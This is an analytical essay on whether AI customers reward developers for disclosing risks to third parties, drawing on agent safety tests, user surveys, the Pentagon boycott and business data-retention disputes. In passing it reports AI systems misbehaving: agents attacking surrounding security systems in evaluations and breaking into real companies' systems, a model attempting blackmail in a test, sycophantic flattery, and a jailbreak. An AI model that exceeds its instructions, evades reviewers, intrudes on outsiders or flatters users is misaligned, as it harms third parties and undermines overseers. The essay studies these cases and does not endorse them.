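Developers can sometimes make a failure reflect well on them by fixing it. For example, OpenAI reported bad behaviour by an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same document where it said that Astra behaved much better.

### Defects that also threaten the buyer

That comparison was about whether agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, exceed their instructions. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and gave the models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just blocked an action. OpenAI called Astra its "most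 aligned model to date".

OpenAI ran these tests itself in simulated settings, so they don't measure how often either model would misbehave in normal use. But OpenAI had a good commercial reason to publish the results. A customer doesn't want an agent that ignores her restrictions, because it may ignore one that protects her files. The same agent might also attack an outsider, so she and the outsider both benefit if the developer fixes it.

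Suppose that the worst agent causes $30 of expected loss to its buyer and $50 to outsiders, the best causes neither, and the others are spread evenly in between. If disclosure costs $5, two-thirds of developers disclose even when buyers are selfish. If buyers weigh each dollar of outsiders' losses as 20 cents of their own (an α of 0.2), three-quarters do. If the defect hurt only outsiders, none would disclose at that α. A developer that fixed the worst agent and proved it could charge a selfish buyer $30 more, and the fix would also spare outsiders $50 of expected loss.

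This works only when buyers and outsiders have the same interest. An agent that breaks into another company's database may finish its owner's task sooner than one that stops to ask permission. If the owner expects to escape the consequences, she may prefer the agent that breaks in, and the comparison between b and αk applies again.

### What a selfish buyer would want to know

A selfish customer would usually ignore a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and she may resent strict safeguards if they interrupt ordinary biology work. Amodei says rivals sometimes use this against Anthropic in sales pitches.

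The customer also has little reason to ask how well a developer protects its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The theft would endanger outsiders and deprive the developer of a valuable secret, but the customer's own assistant would work as before. She might worry if poor protection suggested that her files were also at risk.

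Developers' internal use of their models is even further from a customer's concerns. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report how independently these models work, how people supervise them and how well the safeguards work. They expect the benefits to go mainly to governments, auditors and the public, and don't discuss customers as an audience. They warn that such reports could reveal research plans to rivals, and that admitting to limited human oversight could attract scrutiny.

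Some facts about internal use make good advertising, however. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an average fourfold increase in productivity among employees using Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI's researchers used its coding product, Codex, to help debug Codex's own training. A customer may be impressed that a developer relies on its own model and not ask who checks the model's work.

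The table gives the likely reactions of a customer with an α of zero. Entries marked "Inference" follow from her interests, because there is no direct evidence of how customers react.

| Kind of information | Likely reaction of a self-interested buyer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Indifference to the danger, and some irritation if safeguards block legitimate work | Inference, though Amodei's remark about rivals supports the second part |
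| Cyber capability | Attraction, either to use it for defence or because it suggests a better model | Companies sought access to Mythos for defence, partly with official encouragement; the appeal to other customers is inference |
| Exceeding instructions | Aversion, unless the agent helps her at somebody else's expense | Inference, though OpenAI's promotion of Astra's test results fits it |
| Security of model weights | Indifference, unless weak security suggests that her own data is at risk | Inference |
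| Risks from internal use | Indifference to the risks, and possibly attraction to claims about productivity | Inference |

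## What users of AI assistants have rewarded and punished

Users have a selfish reason to object when an AI assistant treats them badly, and many say they would pay to avoid it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 to find out how much they would pay. Zou works for Profound, a commercial firm.

Each participant made six choices between two imaginary monthly plans, or neither. The plans differed at random in price and in three other features: whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the provider trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. An extra dollar a month made people about one percentage point less likely to pick a plan, while a promise of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely to pick it. Zou calculates that this promise was worth as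 much as a discount of $11.20 a month, compared with $6.46 for no sponsored answers and $2.97 for no training.

People would pay $9.45 a month to avoid human review for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. But all three features in the experiment protect the user, so the results don't measure what she would pay to protect anyone else. For comparison, a user with an α of 0.2 would pay $11.20 a month for a safer model only if it spared strangers $56 of expected harm every month.

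Users only said what they would pay, and their past behaviour suggests some caution about those answers. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a more private plan. Many of the others may not have known what they were accepting, since about 60% couldn't say whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Users who did know had adopted 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, than similar users who didn't. An extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only half that difference. This doesn't prove that informing people would change their behaviour, because those who want to protect themselves are more likely to look up the policy. Still, if most users don't know whether their assistant trains on their own conversations, very few will know which weapons tests a developer left out.

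Zou also excluded the "neither" answers when estimating the dollar values, so the figures describe people comparing two plans and don't measure how many would rather go without an assistant. Many users seem to tolerate things they would pay to avoid. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in 2026, and by the end of the year the advertising was earning an annualised $3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). However, an advertisement beside an answer may bother people less than a sponsored answer.

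### Bids for a privacy label

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with small amounts of real money, in which 50 coins were worth a dollar. The 610 participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or let an AI system personalise it, which raised its value to 35. To get the better basket, they had to hand over data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, and a leak would raise a later price by 30 coins. A comparison group faced no leak, but a lottery could impose the same surcharge.

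When participants knew that the chance of the surcharge was 30%, about half chose personalisation, whether the cause was a leak or a lottery. Others knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Of these, 56% of the lottery group still chose personalisation, compared with 42% of those who had to share their preferences and 34% of those who had to share their age, gender and income. An AI provider with a 30% leak rate would apparently have kept more customers by stating that figure than by giving only the range, which supports the unraveling argument for risks that customers bear themselves.

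Participants then bid for a label that would let them avoid leaky systems in a second round. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who bid at least that much bought the label at that price, so participants did best by bidding exactly what the label was worth to them. The label could not be worth more than 15 coins to someone interested only in money, because personalisation added only 15 coins to the basket. Yet participants who had chosen personalisation in the first round bid 17.7 coins on average, while the others bid 13.6.

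People in the lottery group bid about as much to avoid the lottery as others bid to avoid a leak, so the high bids probably have little to do with privacy, though Erlei and colleagues see strong demand for transparency in them. Some participants may also have misunderstood the procedure. The experiment does show that people will pay a fair amount to remove a risk to their own earnings if a label identifies safe products perfectly, but a label about dangers to strangers would not save its buyers any money.

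### Complaints about the product

Users react quickly when a product they like gets worse. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter people so much that many called it unusable, and OpenAI reversed the change after a week. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts this episode and another later that year, when users protested at losing GPT-4o and Sam Altman restored it for paying customers.

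The second protest grew into a movement called Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) categorised its members' demands. Some wanted companies to disclose and explain major changes to their models, but this was transparency about the product they were using. Others wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour, including safety mechanisms. In October 2025, Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and promised a version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o. Pressure from users can therefore work against safety measures, even ones meant to protect those users.

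*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit posts about several companies' releases and found the most favourable reaction to Claude 4, the release whose system card reported blackmail. Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release with an adverse reaction, and one of the two main reasons was a new weekly limit on how much customers could use Claude. Reddit users aren't typical customers, but they probably follow AI news more closely than most, and they seem to have minded a usage limit more than a report of blackmail.

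### The revolt over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

The largest user revolt so far was over a Pentagon contract, not the quality of the product. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models in February 2026 and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon late that day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, valued the deal at up to $200 million.

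American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday than on Friday, according to Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, written for the app-data company Sensor Tower. News outlets around the world repeated the figure. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% the same day, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

A rise of 295% means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but Lee doesn't give the number on either day, so the loss could have been trivial or serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT had 100 million American users and that 50,000 of them uninstalled it on a normal day. Saturday's rise would then have added 147,500 uninstalls, or about 0.15% of users. Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged three times their usual level, which would bring the extra losses to 400,000 people,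 or 0.4%. If 500,000 people uninstalled the app on a normal day, the extra losses over those four days would be 4%.

Sensor Tower's estimates of how many people used ChatGPT are more informative. Daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but Lee puts the number only 2% below the previous week. Visits to the website fell more and were 17% lower on Sunday than a week earlier. A customer can also delete ChatGPT from her phone without cancelling her subscription, and keep using it on her laptop.

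Claude's rise to first place needs similarly careful interpretation, because it had been climbing for weeks. It rose from 124th in the App Store on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, before the final week of the dispute. Anthropic had also run a Super Bowl commercial mocking advertisements in ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) dates the steepest rise in new subscribers to late January through February, and attributes it to new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute.

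### What remained months later

ChatGPT had more than half of the market for AI assistants in January and 46.4% at the end of May, when Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. The revolt may explain some of the loss, but *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) mentions several other possible causes, including the introduction of advertisements. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) points to the advantage Gemini gets from Google's other products. Google also signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, so Gemini was a poor choice for people who left ChatGPT out of principle.

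ChatGPT lost share while gaining users because its rivals grew faster. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT grew 62% over the year, compared with 640% for Claude. But Claude grew from a much smaller base. A 62% rise to a billion users means ChatGPT's app gained about 380 million people, more than Claude's total of 245 million users (Digital Today, 2026).

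Claude kept some of its new customers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports on card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The number paying for Claude grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, and it kept rising after a jump in March that followed the dispute. The data exclude free users and business contracts, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* notes, and they can't show why anyone subscribed.

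YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used email receipts to follow about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. Among people who began with both, 24.7% ended up with only Claude and 5.0% with only ChatGPT. Those who dropped one of the two were therefore about five times as likely to keep Claude as ChatGPT, though many may have preferred it for programming. Without figures for an ordinary six months, we can't tell how many of the departures were related to the Pentagon.

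The revolt did no obvious lasting damage to OpenAI's revenue, which reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue might have grown faster without the revolt, and these totals include businesses, which choose suppliers for different reasons. A poorly received model had a clearer effect on sales. Hindustan Times describes a surge in sales after the launch of GPT-6 in September, then two months without growth, which people familiar with the matter blamed largely on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2.

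### Why people left

Only some of the anger over the agreement was concern for third parties, since domestic surveillance could affect American users themselves. OpenAI's concession addressed the fear of surveillance. Singh (2026), in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*, reports that Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to make clear that its AI should not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that agencies such as the National Security Agency would not be able to rely on it. The changes Singh describes didn't cover autonomous weapons, which would mostly kill people who aren't OpenAI's customers.

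Some users did object to the weapons. Futurism's *Humongous Numbers of People Are Uninstalling ChatGPT as Anti-OpenAI Sentiment Surges* describes one of the most popular posts ever on ChatGPT's Reddit forum, which told subscribers "You are training a war machine" and asked for proof that they had cancelled. The post accuses subscribers of complicity, but the article also mentions reports that the American military used Claude to help select targets for missile strikes in Iran, so users who switched to Claude may still be complicit.

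For others, the agreement was one more reason to dislike a company they associated with Donald Trump. The boycott campaign QuitGPT began in early February, weeks before the agreement. According to The News International's *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026), it originally objected to large political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, including to a pro-Trump group, and to the immigration agency ICE's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost its contract, which may have made Claude more appealing to his opponents. According to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026), by June the campaign was about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. QuitGPT's website claims that 4 million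 people have joined. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would be less than 0.4% of its 1.1 billion monthly users.

The dispute also brought Claude customers by putting a fairly little-known product on the front pages, and some may have downloaded it out of curiosity rather than in protest. Claude became the top free iPhone app in six other countries, including Germany and Canada, where a promise not to spy on Americans would protect few people. Users there may have objected to the weapons or to Trump, or may just have been curious.

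In June, Zou found that 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. The equivalent figures for non-users of ChatGPT and Gemini were 54% and 60%. Claude's lower figure among non-users is some evidence that Anthropic's refusal didn't impress the public in general, but some of the people it did impress had presumably become users by then, which would lower trust among the remaining non-users.

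*Pathways to AGI* is more hopeful, arguing that the surge suggests Anthropic's mission and commercial interests align more than critics had assumed. OpenAI's quick concessions give this view some support. Altman was promising changes within days, when few users had left for good, so a developer may respond to public embarrassment long before it loses much revenue, although users were not Altman's only critics.

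The revolt is weaker evidence that customers would punish a developer for hiding a danger. They reacted to news of something OpenAI had done, not to a safety report or the lack of one. Anthropic had just refused the same customer, so anyone could see the difference between the two companies without reading a technical document. Switching was also easy, because Claude was free to try and Anthropic had recently added a way to import a user's saved memories from another assistant. When a developer leaves out a test result, there is usually no announcement to anger customers and no rival in the news for doing the opposite.

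News about safeguards doesn't seem to provoke the same reaction. In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to shut down its most powerful models over a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The Next Web wrote that the clash appeared to have helped Anthropic with consumers, but the card data in its report end in mid-May, before the order. Customers may have seen the order as another fight between Anthropic and Trump's government rather than a warning about the product.

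### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have measured how much AI customers would pay to reduce a third-party or catastrophic risk. Zou's method could measure this with different features and real payment. Participants might receive $40 and choose repeatedly among two paid plans and a free basic assistant. The researchers would carry out one randomly selected choice for each participant, so that she paid the price, got the assistant for a month and bore any loss that came with it. The free option matters because only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

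| Feature of the plan | Possible values | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $10, $20 or $30 | How much a dollar matters to the buyer |
| Buyer's own expected loss | $0, $5 or $10 | Whether she treats own risk like a higher price |
| Strangers' expected loss | $0, $5 or $50 | Her weight on others' harm (α) |
| Safety report | Published or withheld | How she interprets silence |

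The harm to strangers also has to be real, or participants can be generous without giving anything up. Researchers can't expose a hospital to hackers, but they can give a stranger some money and take it away with a known probability when a participant buys a harmful plan, much as Bartling, Weber and Yao did in their laboratory markets. A 10% chance of taking $50 from the stranger would count as $5 of expected harm. The researchers could then work out α from participants' choices, as in the Cologne experiment. They should state the buyer's own risk separately, because she may otherwise assume that a developer who is careless with strangers will also be careless with her files.

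To test how buyers interpret a missing report, the experiment needs sellers with a motive to hide bad news. Some participants could act as sellers and earn money from each sale. In a second group, a coin toss would decide whether buyers saw the report, and buyers would know this, so they would have no reason to find a missing report suspicious. Suppose buyers would pay $0.20 to spare strangers $1 of harm (α = 0.2), and plans whose sellers withheld the report did strangers $40 of harm on average. Sceptical buyers would then pay $8 less for one of these plans than for a plan proven harmless. If they paid only $4 less, they would be treating the plans as if each did $20 of harm, half the true figure. A prominent notice about missing reports might help correct that mistake, but it would achieve little if α were close to zero.

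Each participant would have to make many more than six choices, because a small group that cares a great deal may not be visible in the average α. If 3% of users cared that much, a sample of 2,000 would contain only about 60 of them. Some participants should also see a single level of harm while others see several, to check whether people respond to the size of the harm only when they can compare levels. If the researchers used bidding instead of choices, they could include a voucher of known value to detect the kind of overbidding that Erlei and colleagues found.

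An experiment that takes money from a bystander still doesn't show how people react to a possible pandemic. To study that, researchers could have participants choose between real models with different results on published weapons-related tests, then give them a month's subscription to the one they picked. Their choices could be used to estimate the dollar value they place on a better test result, but not α, because nobody knows how much expected harm corresponds to each result.

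The most convincing test would take place outside the laboratory, where people don't know that anyone is studying their generosity. A company that resells several developers' models could show a comparison of the developers' safety reports to a random half of its visitors, then record what each group bought and whether they renewed. Hainmueller and colleagues tested coffee labels in much the same way.

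## What business customers ask of AI developers

Business customers have more power over AI developers than individual users do, because they buy in bulk and employ lawyers and security staff to examine what they buy. The investment-research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and that more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. If any customers can make developers disclose risks that fall on third parties, business customers probably can.

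### The case that safety sells

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and cofounder, believes customers reward safety. WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* reports on an interview she gave in December 2025, after David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get the regulation it wanted. She argued that the world will get AI's full benefit only if developers make the risks manageable, and said "that's why we talk about it so much". Briefly's summary of the interview quotes her as saying "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" and reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude.

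Her brother Dario has made a similar argument. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. If he is right, research that makes models easier to control and understand both attracts customers and protects third parties.

The argument that customers reward disclosure is strongest for companies that depend heavily on a model. A person whose assistant makes a mistake can ask again, but a bank that has built a model into its payment system could lose money and clients, or end up in court. The bank expects to use the model for years, so it wants a supplier that admits faults early. It can question the developer before signing and write the answers into the contract, which makes a false answer risky for the developer. The developer can also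 answer in private, which makes disclosure less damaging because it avoids headlines like those that followed Anthropic's report that its model had attempted blackmail in a test.

Large customers are also hard to replace. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. If they spent equal amounts, each paid roughly $550 million. If either had spent a tenth less, Anthropic would have lost about $50 million in revenue, the same amount that disclosure cost the developer in the earlier example.

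Business customers could probably force AI developers to disclose a great deal. Customers who want safety for themselves may not be willing to pay for the safety of third parties, though Amodei is surely right that nobody asks for a less safe product.

### What companies want to know

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests that companies ask AI developers whether they keep prompts, answers, logs or usage data, and whether any person can read the customer's content. Willing also suggests asking where developers store monitoring data, who holds the encryption keys, and which countries have legal power over the servers. These questions concern the customer's own information. Willing also tells companies to consider what their agents may do and whether they can audit it. That would protect outsiders as well, since an agent with fewer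 permissions can do less damage to anyone.

Willing's questions concentrated on data because she was writing about a dispute over it, but some of America's largest banks had the same focus. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose membership includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, spent months working out with Anthropic what a major bank would need before it could use the most capable models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) lists their requirements, which cover who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look. The banks may have raised other dangers elsewhere.

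Much of a bank's data is about its clients, who neither buy nor sell the AI model. Protecting them reduces a third-party risk, but the bank has selfish reasons to do it, because clients can leave and regulators can punish it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that companies have to notify their own customers and update contracts before they trust a new supplier with data. A hospital attacked with the same model cannot put similar pressure on the bank.

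Companies seem to be suspicious when AI developers don't explain what they do with customers' data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relaying a report by The Information, discusses C Spire, a telecoms company whose contracts stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training models on its data but let them collect technical usage data. C Spire believes this includes which applications the models connect to, and worries that the developers may also record what models do between answers. It thinks neither developer has explained this clearly.

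Some executives don't believe what developers tell them. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports fears that the two companies quietly use customers' intellectual property to improve their models, although both say they don't train on business customers' data. Customers can't easily check that promise, which may be why many want to hold the encryption keys themselves.

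| What buyers want to know | Who would bear the loss | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores conversations and who can read them | The buyer and its clients | The banks that worked with Anthropic |
| What usage data the developer collects | The buyer | C Spire |
| Whether the developer will learn trade secrets | The buyer | Executives described by Forlini |
| Whether somebody is misusing the buyer's account | The buyer and outsiders | Customers consulted by Anthropic |
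| What an agent may do and whether the buyer can audit it | The buyer and outsiders | Willing, as advice to buyers |

None of these buyers asked how much a model would help a stranger build a weapon, or how well the developer protects the model's weights. They may not care, or they may expect governments to deal with these risks.

### Thirty days of customers' data

Many regulated companies wanted zero data retention, under which the developer analyses each prompt and answer and then discards them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, and required these customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The requirement burdened these customers and would mainly benefit other people.

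Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Each step of a spying campaign, for example, may look harmless. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations, but a small group of reviewers could look at those that automated systems had flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. The retention practices didn't affect individual users, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

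The policy also gave customers some protection, because Anthropic had seen criminals use login details stolen from businesses. But outsiders were the likely victims of most of the attacks Anthropic wanted to detect, while customers bore the whole risk to their own secrets. Anthropic expected them to object. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes a company report that predicted the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

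Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 almost immediately while its lawyers studied the new terms, according to a report by The Verge relayed in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Babu, 2026). Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes Microsoft's concern that a rival might see them during an investigation. Microsoft was already ending its employees' licences for Anthropic's coding tool, so it may have had less to lose by refusing than other customers did. Meanwhile, its subsidiary GitHub offered Fable 5 to its own customers, with a notice that the model required data retention (GitHub, 2026).

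Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia used Fable only for tasks that didn't involve sensitive data and used its own AI system for the rest. The drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude for some work but banned employees from giving it proprietary data. The weapons maker Northrop Grumman ran freely available models on servers with no outside connection.

A large American utility planned a trial to test whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure. It cancelled when Anthropic wouldn't make an irrevocable promise of zero data retention. A faulty model running that infrastructure could cut off electricity to many people, but the talks broke down over data. The utility would presumably have looked into blackouts during the trial, so the cancellation doesn't show that it ignored them.

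A consultant told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the policy. In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses that they could lose their know-how by relying on the leading AI developers. Microsoft's warning was partly a sales pitch, because the company sells an alternative in which models run on isolated servers that send nothing to outside AI companies.

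OpenAI also saw an opportunity. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting its employees read them. On 1 September, less than three months after introducing its policy, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the change as a response to customer feedback, along with a price cut of about 25% for typical work. OpenAI's offer probably added pressure, but Anthropic had been designing the system with customers for months.

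| Arrangement | Where the data is | Can software find patterns across requests? | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional zero retention | The developer discards it | No | Nobody at the developer |
| Anthropic's June policy | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | Yes | A few approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's new system | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | Yes | The customer |
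| OpenAI's new system | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer, who can share it with OpenAI |

Anthropic released a test version of its monitoring system in November. When the software finds something suspicious, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic. The customer decides what to do, and Anthropic can't see the conversation. Some protection for third parties remained because customers objected more to Anthropic's employees reading their data than to automatic monitoring.

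An example with invented numbers shows why companies might accept the second arrangement but not the first. Suppose Anthropic's June policy would cost a bank $1 million a year in legal work and risk to its secrets, and spare outsiders $3 million of expected harm. A bank with an α of 0.2 values that protection at $600,000, so it refuses. If the bank can store the data itself for only $50,000, it accepts. So would a bank with an α of 0.02, which values the protection at $60,000. Even a completely selfish bank might accept, to catch thieves using its account.

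Outsiders did lose some protection, though. If a company's own employees are misusing a model, the company may be slow to act on an alert, and the developer can no longer read the conversation to see how serious the problem is. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can also use Fable with zero retention until they move to the new system. Anthropic still checks each of their requests as it arrives, but it no longer searches for patterns across those requests, a step it called necessary in June.

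The dispute also shows that business customers read a developer's terms closely, at least when those terms affect them. Few individual users would read them as closely. Companies also had help from advisers such as the research firm Forrester, which told clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that it had prepared material for discussing the release with their boards. But companies used this attention to get better terms for themselves. The more than 100 customers that advised Anthropic were also a self-selected group of large buyers, so smaller companies may have wanted something else.

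We can't tell how many sales the policy prevented. GitHub suspended access to Fable 5 three days after the release, following an announcement by Anthropic, so for a time customers couldn't buy it there, whatever they thought of the terms.

### After developers' agents broke into other companies' systems

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The victims were third parties, so these disclosures came close to testing how companies react when a supplier's AI harms somebody else.

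Forlini reports that such incidents made companies more afraid that AI models would copy their data or publish it without permission. News of such incidents raises s in the formula, the buyer's own expected loss. A developer could therefore lose sales by disclosing an attack on an outsider, even if every customer's α were zero.

Companies looked for ways to depend less on the leading developers, including running freely available models themselves. They had other reasons for this, particularly the dispute over data. Running a model on their own servers also doesn't necessarily protect outsiders, since no developer is watching for attacks on other people.

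Customers' demands also changed. Anthropic says businesses want better monitoring of agents, extending the checks they have long made on employees. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the system released in November looks for agents that go beyond what a user intended, for instance by breaking into internal databases or external systems. Such monitoring probably helps outsiders, but Anthropic was already working on the system when it disclosed the incidents, and companies have their own reasons to want to know what their agents are doing.

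Companies seldom announce why they leave a supplier, so revenue is easier to observe than cancelled contracts, though it is weaker evidence of concern for third parties. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, when the incidents became public, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the growth over the previous quarter at 45%, slightly less than OpenAI's.

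This growth doesn't show that customers were indifferent. If Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have grown by 60%, customers spent about $1.7 billion (9%) less than they would have. thezvi calls the actual growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards and suggests data retention, unpopular models and the strength of GPT-6 Astra as causes. Concern about the intrusions could also have contributed, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

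Growth among existing customers can also hide departures. PitchBook estimated before the incidents that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier, after subtracting those who had left. The total would still rise by 40% if customers responsible for a tenth of revenue left and the others spent 56% more. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so a worried company can also move half its work elsewhere without cancelling.

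Customers who wanted to punish one developer had few good alternatives, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported intrusions. Each customer's share of the harm may also have been small. If the intrusions had cost outsiders $100 million, that would be $333 for each of 300,000 business customers. A customer that gave outsiders' losses a fifth of the weight of its own (α = 0.2) would count that as $67, and hardly any company would replace a useful supplier over that amount.

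Anthropic has told investors that safety failures could damage its brand and business. Morningstar, an investment-research firm, similarly expects in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that failures by AI agents could weaken companies' trust and slow their use of AI. These are warnings about what might happen, and a finance professor points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies selling shares to the public routinely list many risks. Still, the warnings suggest that a link between safety and sales is plausible for harms that customers fear for themselves.

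### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Many business customers are deployers, which build a developer's model into products of their own, like the travel agencies in the example from Tsoy.

In his model, the developer first decides how much safety training to give its AI system. Each deployer then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell. Only the deployers lose money directly from accidents, so the developer's one reason to prevent them is that deployers will pay more for a safer system.

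A deployer's cost per unit, apart from the fee, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b reflects how much accidents cost the deployer. The deployer trains on k examples of its own and the developer on n. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer with more training. The exponent ρ is less than one because the developer's examples fit the deployer's business less well. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples help as much as 100 of the deployer's.

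A deployer buys fewer examples when outsiders bear part of the harm. Leaving aside the developer's training, suppose β is 1, each example costs $1, and the total expected harm is $1 million divided by the number of examples. A deployer that bears all the harm does best with 1,000 examples, which cost $1,000 and leave $1,000 of harm. A deployer that bears only a quarter of the harm does best with 500 examples, which doubles the total harm to $2,000, of which $1,500 falls on outsiders. A deployer that bears none of the harm buys no examples.

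Competition gives deployers an extra reason to prevent accidents that cost them money. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This supports Daniela Amodei's argument as it applies to risks that deployers bear themselves. However, competition also reduces deployers' profits, and Tsoy finds that this can lower total investment in safety.

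The developer may still invest too little, because it pays for its safety training before it negotiates its fees. Suppose deployers pay a flat subscription, the developer captures half the gain from each deal, and ρ is 0.5. As long as deployers add some training of their own, the developer uses a quarter as many examples as would maximise the industry's profit. The deployers would be willing to pay for more if they acted together, but each negotiates alone.

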